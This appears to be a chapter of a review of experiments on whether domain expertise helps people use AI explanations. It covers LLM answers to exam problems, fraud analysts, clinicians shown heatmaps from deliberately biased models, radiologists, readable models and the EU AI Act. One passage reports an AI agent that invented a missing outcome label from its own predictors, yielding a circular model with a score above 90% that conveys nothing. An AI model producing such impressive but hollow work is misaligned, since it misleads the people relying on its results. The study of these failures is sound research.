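Most experiments classify each participant as an expert or a novice for the whole experiment. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) instead asked participants whether they could solve each problem. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants first said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem given time, or could not solve it. They then judged whether the AI was right, and lost part of a bonus for each misjudgement.

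The participants were split evenly into five groups. One saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning the model wrote before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each cell below gives the share of correct judgements, followed in brackets by "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the problem | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
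|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Argument for | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who said they knew the answer scored highest with no explanation, but with the summary they scored within a percentage point of that and had lower false trust. People who could not solve the problem scored higher with every kind of explanation than with none. Their best score was 58.9%, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 80% that people reached by knowing the answer.

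The first column is less reliable than it looks. The published breakdown does not give the number of judgements behind each figure, but 61.5% and 76.9% match 8 and 10 out of 13, so some cells may contain very few judgements. The procedure also differed between the columns. Only participants who claimed to know the answer had to write it down before they saw the AI's. Committing to an answer first may make people more critical of a different one, whether or not they know the subject. The problems that people claim to know are also probably easier.

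### Data scientists and novices with the same AI agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an AI agent for 30 minutes. The task, taken from a hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record whether anyone had left, as the instructions stated.

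Without guidance, the agent tended to make up the missing label from the same columns it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings as having left, then find that few meetings predict leaving. Such a model can score above 90% without providing any information about who actually leaves. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had this fault.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants about the model, its features, the invented label and the circularity, to test whether they understood what they had produced. The eight participants who rated their own data-science expertise highest averaged 51%. Novices averaged 22%, and none scored above 60%. Two experts and no novices recognised that their model was circular.

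Three of the eight experts scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 82%. The low scorers had left nearly everything to the AI. One of them gave the work to three subagents, looked at none of the intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Expertise helped people who used it to inspect the work. Inspecting took time, and the notebooks of people with high understanding were on average 30% complete, compared with 76% for the rest.

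This is indirect evidence about model explanations, because participants were trying to understand a piece of work rather than an account of why a model made a prediction. It also cannot separate domain knowledge from model knowledge, because the task was about data science and the people who knew the domain also knew how models go wrong. A human-resources manager might have known far more about why employees leave and still have missed the circular label. Any study that compares data scientists with everyone else has the same problem, and it is hard to recruit novices who differ in only one kind of knowledge.

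### Fraud analysts and random explanations

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts, who clearly have domain knowledge, review real online purchases from a large retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and the analysts review the rest. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

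The experiment had seven conditions with 500 purchases each. In the first, the analysts saw only the details of the purchase. In the second, they also saw the model's risk score. The next three each added an attribution from one method, either SHAP, LIME or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. The last two added fake explanations, one using randomly picked features and the other using irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. "Revenue lost" is the percentage of revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, compared with perfect decisions.

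| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| SHAP added | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| TreeInterpreter added | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| LIME added | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Random features added | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Irrelevant features added | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

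The score made the analysts faster. Genuine explanations slowed them down again, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and did not significantly improve anything the retailer cared about. Showing analysts random features worked about as well as showing them real attributions.

The analysts knew enough about fraud to tell sensible explanations from fake ones, but their decisions were no better with the sensible ones. With the fake explanations, they were less confident in their decisions and rated the information they had as much poorer. With LIME, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, up from 24% with the score alone.

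The experiment had only three analysts, so their thousands of decisions can show a good deal about them but little about how fraud analysts vary. Amarasinghe and colleagues also could not account for differences in experience. The fake explanations came last, when the analysts may have already learned to ignore explanations. Unlike in their normal work, the analysts got no feedback that might have taught them to use the attributions. The experiment shows that expertise was not sufficient here, but without a novice group it can't show whether novices would have done worse.

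An earlier experiment with the same retailer had more favorable results for explanations. Its analysts were much less accurate with the model's score than without it, but regained much of the lost accuracy when they also saw explanations. However, half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those analysts review in practice, and all mistakes counted equally. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well an expert does this job. At the real fraud rate, someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any row of the table, but would stop no fraud.

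### Lay participants standing in for experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so many researchers recruit members of the public instead. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) acknowledge doing this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, and describe lay people as a "proxy" that can reveal general patterns of behaviour. Their participants were not experts at the task, which was to predict people's incomes, but they practised first and could see statistics about the domain as they worked. Their accuracy was only 10% below the model's, which the researchers take as a sign that this preparation worked.

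Using lay participants in place of experts is reasonable for some purposes. If lay participants misread the direction of a bar in a chart, experts who have never seen such a chart may well misread it too. The substitution is less convincing when readers are supposed to use their own knowledge to interpret the explanation. Someone who has practised on a few cases and has a table of statistics may predict incomes quite well and still not know why an attribution is odd.

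Amarasinghe and colleagues think that simplified experiments may make explanations look more useful than they are, but explanations do not always do well in studies that use stand-ins for the real users. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) describes one such study, about matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text thought it helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. The senior academics who do this work might have known which highlights to ignore. If Wang and Yin are right that explanations help more in subjects people know, testing on lay people could make an explanation look less useful than it would be in practice.

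### Better reading or less need for explanations

An experiment can distinguish these two effects of domain knowledge only if it tests both kinds of reader with and without explanations. The useful figure is then

$$(\text{with}-\text{without})_{\text{knows more}}-(\text{with}-\text{without})_{\text{knows less}}$$

where each term is a score, such as the percentage of correct judgements. A positive result means that explanations do more for people who know the subject. A negative one means that they do less. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the summary of the model's reasoning changed accuracy by −0.8 points for people who knew the answer and +10.3 points for people who could not solve the problem, so the figure is −11.1. It is negative for the other three kinds of explanation too. Some of this is unavoidable, since people who already get 80% right have less room to improve. Wang and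 Yin's results point the other way, because explanations improved trust calibration only in the subject people felt they knew.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the reader knows enough to determine the answer. This matches Chen and colleagues' distinction between emulation and discovery tasks. A student who can solve an integral has no use for an explanation of the AI's answer, but no reader knows enough to be sure whether a defendant will reoffend.

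So far, the evidence that knowledge makes explanations less necessary is stronger than the evidence that it makes people better at using them. Knowing the answer made a difference of over 30 percentage points in the exam problems, while trust improved only slightly in the reoffending task. The fraud experiment is probably the closest to a direct test of whether knowledge helps people use explanations, because the analysts often could not tell from the details whether a purchase was fraudulent. Their domain knowledge improved their opinion of the explanations but not their decisions.

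A better test would use cases that experts cannot settle on their own. Some explanations would contain faults that only an expert would recognise, and the model would usually be wrong when those faults appeared. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would first learn the relevant facts about the subject but nothing about models. If they then correctly overruled the model, but only when they could see its explanations, the improvement would have to come from reading the explanations better.

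## What clinicians do with explanations

Only three fraud analysts took part in the experiment with fake explanations. Medicine allows larger tests of whether domain knowledge is enough, because hospitals employ many people with years of training in what the model predicts. If it is, doctors should notice when a diagnostic model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray.

### A pneumonia model that relied on bones

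In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the online survey presented nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as possible causes. They assessed two patients without AI, six with an AI model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions alone (231 clinicians) or with heatmaps of the X-rays (226).

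Three of the six AI-assisted cases used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used deliberately biased models. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes two of the biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

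The heatmaps showed these faults. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes a heatmap for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights areas outside the lungs because the researchers had trained the model to predict age, which shows in bone density, and then presented it as a pneumonia model. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected people to stop relying on the model.

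| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 75.9% |
| Standard model and heatmaps | +4.4 points | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | 61.7% |
| Biased model and heatmaps | −9.1 points | 63.9% |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model (the figures in the table are rounded). This recovery was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as one would expect from models that always predict disease in certain patients.

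Every clinician in the survey knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. The heatmaps showed nearly the same flaw as the lung-cancer model that Fok and Weld thought an expert could catch. Responding correctly also took no unusual medical skill, since a clinician who ignored the biased prediction would have returned to about 73% accuracy.

The participants were younger than average and worked online rather than on a ward. None were radiologists, who read X-rays for a living and might have paid more attention to where the colours were.

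### Why the heatmaps made so little difference

One possible reason is that the clinicians knew too little about models. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Someone who assumes a model is neutral could take a highlighted collarbone for a quirk of the display. The clinicians may also have been too rushed to study the heatmaps, or may have trusted the prediction too much for the heatmap to change their minds. Their answers alone are not enough to tell which of these reasons apply.

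In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recorded what 92 radiologists opened on the screen and for how long. The radiologists scored both breasts in 15 mammograms on a five-point scale of suspicion. They could open suggested scores that were presented as an AI's but had been chosen by the researchers, and 8 of the 30 were wrong. One group could see only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and density of the tissue.

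The radiologists' scores were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Part of this gap could come from differences between the cases, since nobody scored the same mammograms with the opposite advice. But the radiologists' errors also tended to go in the same direction as the AI's. Errors did not differ significantly among the three groups, but each group was small because the 92 radiologists were divided among seven groups in all.

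Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, but opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. They were more accurate on cases to which they gave more than the average time. Those who overruled a wrong suggestion and got the score right took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all cases. But those who went along with a suggestion that was too high took even longer, at 113 seconds, so haste does not fully explain their errors.

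The radiologists apparently responded much more to the particular score in front of them than to their general opinion of AI. Four other groups received all the explanations, and three of those groups first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. The videos made no significant difference.

Evidence about model knowledge is weaker. Radiologists with more experience of AI tools had about the same average error as those with less, 0.06 points against 0.05. But scores that were too high seem to cancel out scores that were too low in these averages, which could hide a real difference. Using an AI tool also doesn't necessarily teach someone how heatmaps go wrong. Teaching clinicians about bias might not be enough if they can only look for it in heatmaps, since the warning in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment didn't change the median rating from people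 who saw heatmaps.

A senior radiologist had drawn the radiologists' heatmaps by hand to mark the most suspicious areas, so unlike Jabbour's, they would have looked sensible even next to a wrong score. Heatmaps therefore failed to protect clinicians whether the maps were visibly wrong or plausible.

Heatmaps can also mislead when shown without a prediction. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities such as fractures in X-rays of arms and hands. The participants answered first without AI, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The researchers deliberately used a weak AI, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table shows accuracy on the examinations that did contain an abnormality.

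| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

The drop after the heatmap was statistically significant for the two groups combined. Perhaps a map that did not highlight a fracture made people doubt that they had seen one. Students also said that the heatmap had changed their minds more often than qualified staff did (23.5% of the time against 14.3%). Experience seems to have helped people keep to their own judgement, which is useful when the AI is poor but does not show that they read the maps any better. The results are rough because each person saw only three examinations and 40 of the 94 used a mobile phone.

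### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians often speak well of explanations, as the German cardiology staff did of SHAP plots. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. For each outcome, the table covers only the studies that measured it directly.

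| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations are useful in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians understand them | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trust the AI more | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnoses improve | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians are less likely to accept wrong advice | 6 | 33% |

The first three rows are based mostly on what clinicians said. The last row, which matters most for safety, is based on only six studies, two of which found that explanations made things worse.

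Some of the 68% for diagnoses is due to the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. In one experiment that the review cites as a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once they also saw a saliency map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. The remaining 0.8 points, about 7 of 875 readings if every surgeon read every scan, was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made because of the maps were wrong.

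Other positive results come from experiments in which the AI's advice was never wrong. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases where the advice was correct. Under those conditions, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy, including an explanation that nobody understands.

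More explanation can reduce accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues report that in a breast-cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy was highest with the simplest version of the AI and fell as the researchers added maps of the tumour's location, while trust did not change. In another experiment, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured saliency maps than with predictions alone.

Few researchers have tested explanations on real patients as they arrive. In one emergency department, 45 physicians had access to an AI that looked for COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays and marked the relevant areas with heatmaps. According to the review, the model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This suggests that they made little use of the system, but the effect of the heatmaps is unclear because there was apparently no version without them. In a study at three centres, explanations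 of ultrasound videos of narrowed neck arteries accompanied a significant improvement in diagnosis.

Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for measuring whether it did. The review cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Yet 21 of the 51 studies only had specialists inspect explanations or asked clinicians for their opinions, without measuring any effect on diagnosis.

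### Explanations in clinical terms

Most of this evidence concerns heatmaps and other attributions, which 37 of the 51 studies used. Ud Din and colleagues found more consistently positive results for example-based (11 studies) and concept-based (6 studies) explanations.

A heatmap only marks a region of the lung, whereas an explanation such as "fluid at the base of the left lung" makes a claim that the doctor can check by looking there for fluid. Past cases can also help if they come with confirmed diagnoses, because they give the doctor new evidence about what tends to be wrong with patients like this one, as past borrowers do for a loan officer.

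In the best example-based result among clinicians, sixteen readers who saw similar cases improved modestly, from 78.8% to 80.9%. Specialists benefited most, which is one of the few signs that domain knowledge helps people use an explanation and doesn't just reduce their need for one. In another study, ten clinicians who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Having to weigh both sides may have kept them from simply accepting an answer.

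The review also gives a lot of weight to an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. In that experiment, counterfactual images (X-rays altered just enough to change the model's prediction) did better than heatmaps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review includes these participants in its total of 861 clinicians, so the true number is closer to 743.

Studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between attribution maps and concept-based explanations. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that such maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations scored lesions more accurately and reported better understanding. These were separate studies with different designs, so something other than the type of explanation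 could explain the different results. In the largest concept-based study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of pregnancy scans useful in about three quarters of cases, though this result again reflects opinion.

Explanations in familiar terms can still mislead clinicians. In a study with six clinicians, scores for medical attributes and typical examples increased their confidence in the AI's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under attribution methods, which understates how much it weakens their conclusion.

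Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a model that dermatology staff could correct. Their network first estimates whether a skin lesion shows each of 22 features that dermatologists have names for, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then predicts from those features alone whether the lesion is malignant. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees each diagnosed ten photographs, which showed either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. If they thought the model was wrong about a feature, they could move a slider to correct it and watch the prediction update. Half of them also saw saliency maps.

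The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model on the same photographs. No group of doctors worked without the concept explanations, so they might have done just as well without them. They initially agreed with the model on 77.5% of the photographs. If they had only two answers to choose from, these figures imply that they were right on about 90% of the photographs the model got right but only about half of those it got wrong, the same rate as guessing.

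The doctors' corrections with the sliders generally made the list of features more accurate, but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. A heatmap could not have revealed this. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors weighed the features differently. Both could identify a lesion as scaly, for example, but give scaliness different weight in the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues also suggest that using the sliders helped doctors calibrate their trust, because doctors had agreed with the model's first prediction on only 65.6% of the photographs where they used them, against 81.8% of the rest. It is at least as likely that disagreement led doctors to use the sliders, since people have more reason to correct a model they already think is wrong. Doctors who also saw saliency maps were right more often than those who did not (81.7% against 75.0%), but with six doctors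 in each group, the difference is four answers out of 60.

Small samples are a problem throughout this research. The median study in the review had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. The more hopeful findings about examples and concepts come mainly from the smaller studies. Heatmaps have also been tested on larger groups, which may be why their results look less promising.

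### The knowledge that was missing

The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had the medical knowledge to see that the heatmaps were wrong. They also needed to know that a model can give a confident answer for an irrelevant reason, and that a heatmap over the bones is a sign of this and a reason to set the prediction aside. They did not need to know how a neural network calculates a heatmap. Medical training does not teach clinicians to recognize this kind of error, and two thirds of those in the experiment had not known such biases were possible. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself.

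Clinicians may not realise that they lack the knowledge to interpret an explanation. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the ophthalmologists often understood less than they thought they did. A doctor who is sure they understand a heatmap has little reason to ask for help with it.

The survey also included no information about how often the model was right about patients like theirs. The clinicians were wrong about 27% of the time without AI, so it was reasonable for them to consider a second opinion, but even an expert in both medicine and machine learning could not have worked out how reliable the model was from one X-ray and one heatmap. A note that the model predicted pneumonia for every patient over 80 would probably have been more useful than the heatmap, and any of the 457 clinicians could have understood it.

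## What high-stakes decisions require of explanations and their readers

Researchers disagree about what people need when a decision can put someone's health, liberty or access to credit at risk. Some want models that people can read directly, and others want more thorough testing. A third group would keep post hoc explanations but limit who uses them and for what. Each approach needs domain knowledge, though from different people and at different times.

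### Replacing black boxes with readable models

A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on a black box when a readable model would predict as well, and that a readable model usually does when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize.

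Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors and informs bail and parole decisions in US courts. In data from Broward County, Florida, a rule with three conditions had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The documentation for COMPAS suggests that the model may itself be simple enough for people to read if the company published it.

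Rudin suspects that such rules exist in many fields. A limited dataset seldom determines a single best model, so many different models predict almost equally well, and a large collection of them probably includes a readable one. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among *n* entries is

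$$1-0.99^{n}$$

which is 73% for 130 entries and 3% for the three that the short rule needs (age, sex and prior offences). Some defendants' bail decisions have depended on such typing errors.

People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know this. A judge who reads the three-condition rule can immediately see that it omits this factor. A list of the features that contributed most to a score would not reveal the omission, because it includes only features the model uses.

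Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race to imitate scores that were calculated without it. Rudin's objection is strong against explanations that imitate a model, but weaker against SHAP values, which are exact answers to a narrow question and were never meant to replace the model.

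Under Rudin's approach, domain experts do most of their work while the model is being built. They help choose the features, decide what "readable" should mean in their field and question the results. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large improvements came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had produced the data.

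Readable models have limits. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did not question an absurd jump in income at age 38, although some had a readable model. Images are also harder to handle than tables of features. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing its throat or feathers with parts of training pictures, about as accurately as ordinary networks. A birdwatcher could check that the network compared two throats, but might not know whether it matched their colour or shape.

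Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The neural networks on the 1990s pneumonia project were more accurate than the readable models, so neither version would have ruled them out, but the team rejected them as unsafe.

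### Relying on tested performance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also distrust post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. They argue that the failures of current methods can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They therefore recommend rigorous internal validation (on patients from the same source as the training data) and external validation (on patients from elsewhere), and warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

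The history of medicine gives some support to the view that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. And if a readable model misses more disease than a black box, choosing it for its readability harms patients.

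On this view, the pneumonia models' predictions were sound, but using the models as planned would have been dangerous. Regulators could approve a model for a stated use, much as they approve a drug for a particular condition. Developers would have to show in a trial that using the model for that purpose improves patients' outcomes.

But tests reveal only what their designers think to measure. The pneumonia models would have passed external validation at any hospital that also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A trial could have exposed the error, but only by putting asthma patients at risk, so someone had to foresee the danger beforehand.

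Averages can hide errors too. Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 test patients, but about only 10 of the 20 who have a rare condition. The overall accuracy of 95% looks good, and nobody will find the problem without checking that group separately. Relying on tests therefore requires domain experts to choose the outcome, the patient groups and the comparison before the test begins. The clinician who later uses the model needs to know what it was tested for and recognise patients to whom the test does not apply.

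Drugs are also an imperfect comparison for decisions about liberty, because a prisoner cannot refuse a risk score the way a patient can usually refuse lithium. Someone denied parole because of a typing error gains nothing from learning that the score is accurate on average. A defender of testing could reply that this person needs to see the inputs and have a right of appeal, neither of which requires explaining the model's reasoning. That reply seems right for a typing error, but less so if the person wants to argue that the score gives a correct input too much weight.

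How much the model decides by itself also matters. In a 2025 review of arguments about medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Keeping post hoc explanations for limited purposes

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help people understand how a black-box model behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The evidence for greater accuracy is mixed at best, since heatmaps made no significant difference in the largest trial with clinicians. Using explanations to justify decisions could even be harmful, because a doctor who cites a plausible heatmap may be giving a reason that played no part in the model's prediction.

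The best-supported benefit of post hoc explanations is that they help people understand how a model behaves, particularly people who can run further tests on it. This suggests limiting them to trained readers and stated purposes, such as looking for faults before a model is released. Explanations can reveal such faults, as they did with the classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them, but saliency maps are mainly useful for confirming faults that someone already suspects. Domain experts and people who know how the data were recorded would therefore have to suggest possible faults for modellers to test.

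Deciding who counts as trained is difficult because experience with machine learning did not reliably help readers in Kaur and colleagues' studies. Testing readers on models with planted faults would be safer than relying on their job titles.

The explanations also need testing. Suleiman and colleagues found that none of the kidney-disease studies that used SHAP, LIME or similar methods had thoroughly validated its explanations with clinicians. Two studies compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation method. If hospitals accepted only explanations tested for their stated purpose, very few would currently qualify for use with patients.

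This approach also offers little to the people affected by the decisions, such as an applicant refused a loan, because few of them will be trained to interpret these explanations. They need a different kind of explanation.

### One refusal and four readers

The bank's model put the applicant's risk of default at 30%, above the limit of 25%, and the explanation attributed 11 points to low income and 9 to high debt. Suppose the applicant has a second job that is missing from the file, and that somebody runs the model again with different inputs:

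| Input to the model | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| File as it stands | 30% | Refused |
| 60% of the debt paid off | 27% | Refused |
| All of the debt paid off | 14% | Approved |
| Second job's income included | 22% | Approved |

The applicant needs to know whether the bank's information is correct and what would change the decision. The attribution could mislead them into thinking that paying off 60% of the debt would remove 60% of the 9 points, lowering the risk to 24.6% and securing the loan. The model predicts 27%, so they would spend the money and still not get the loan. A counterfactual would be more useful, but someone has to choose a suitable one. Rudin notes that the smallest change may differ between individuals. For this applicant, the easiest change is to report income they already have.

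The loan officer needs to know how to verify an income and which facts the model lacks. The attribution is faithful to the model, but the income it uses is wrong. The main danger is that the explanation is plausible, because low income and high debt are ordinary reasons to refuse a loan and give the officer no obvious reason to look further. A note that the file records only an applicant's main job would be more likely to prompt the officer to ask about other income.

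The developer needs to understand the model, the explanation method and how staff fill in each column. A chart of average feature importance could be misleading, because it would rank income and debt first, as the developer expects, and that ranking might not change even if the file understated income for one applicant in twenty. Repayment records would not fully expose the error either, because they do not cover refused applicants.

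The auditor needs to know credit law, statistics, and which groups of people tend to hold two jobs. An attribution can mislead the auditor by giving ethnicity no share in the prediction because it is not an input, even though the missing income could still lead the bank to refuse one ethnic group more often than it should. A simple imitation of the model could cause the opposite mistake by using ethnicity when the bank's model does not. Rudin criticizes ProPublica for a similar mistake. The auditor would do better to compare refusals and defaults between groups and then investigate the inputs behind any difference.

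None of these readers could easily solve the whole problem alone. The applicant knows about the second job, and the officer can verify it. The developer can estimate how many other files have the same fault, and the auditor can find out whom it affects most.

### Interpretation as joint work

Companies already divide the work in a similar way, according to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including banks, hospital suppliers and transport firms, and distinguished three roles. Builders develop the model, consumers use its output, and breakers look for its faults. Breakers include domain experts, product managers and auditors. One person can have more than one role.

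The work of explaining a model often starts before the model exists. One data scientist in finance first asks clients to describe what drives the outcome, without mentioning machine learning, and then goes through the available variables with them. In heavily regulated industries, some model builders and auditors write a "model white paper" that explains what each feature means and why using it does not create a legal risk.

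Once a model exists, builders and breakers agree on test cases for which they know how it should behave. Builders also look at which features matter most. One consultant found that the top features were usually banal and that the fifth or sixth was more likely to reveal something new. Another interviewee had found that LIME's results varied too much from one run to the next. A doctor who builds hospital models described feedback meetings about every three weeks, with the team revising the models between meetings.

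Joint work also brings conflicting interests. Interviewees from finance reported that sales representatives are often keener than customers to know why the bank refused a loan, because the representatives want more loans approved. They look for explanations that show how to turn a refusal into an approval. Such explanations could reveal that an applicant left out a second job, but they could also encourage someone to adjust the form until the model approves the loan.

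Hong and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of the 22 described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Most of what the interviews report about domain experts therefore comes from other people. The interviews show that these practitioners commonly work with domain experts, but not how many errors this catches.

A review could combine these practices with precautions suggested by the experiments on hidden faults:

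| Stage | Domain experts | Modellers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Explain how staff record each input and how past decisions affected the outcomes | State what the model is for and propose features |
| Before seeing explanations | Write test cases and predict the direction of the main effects | Plant a known fault and check that the explanation method shows it |
| In review meetings | Judge surprising patterns and a random sample of cases | Test whether the model relies on any suspected signal |
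| After release | Report decisions that look wrong | Look for changes in the data and rerun the test cases |

The first stage is probably the most valuable. Without needing to understand an attribution, a loan officer could mention at that stage that files omit second jobs, and a doctor could mention that asthma patients go straight to intensive care.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for both explanations and their readers when a system is "high-risk", a category that includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people who oversee a system understand its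 limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

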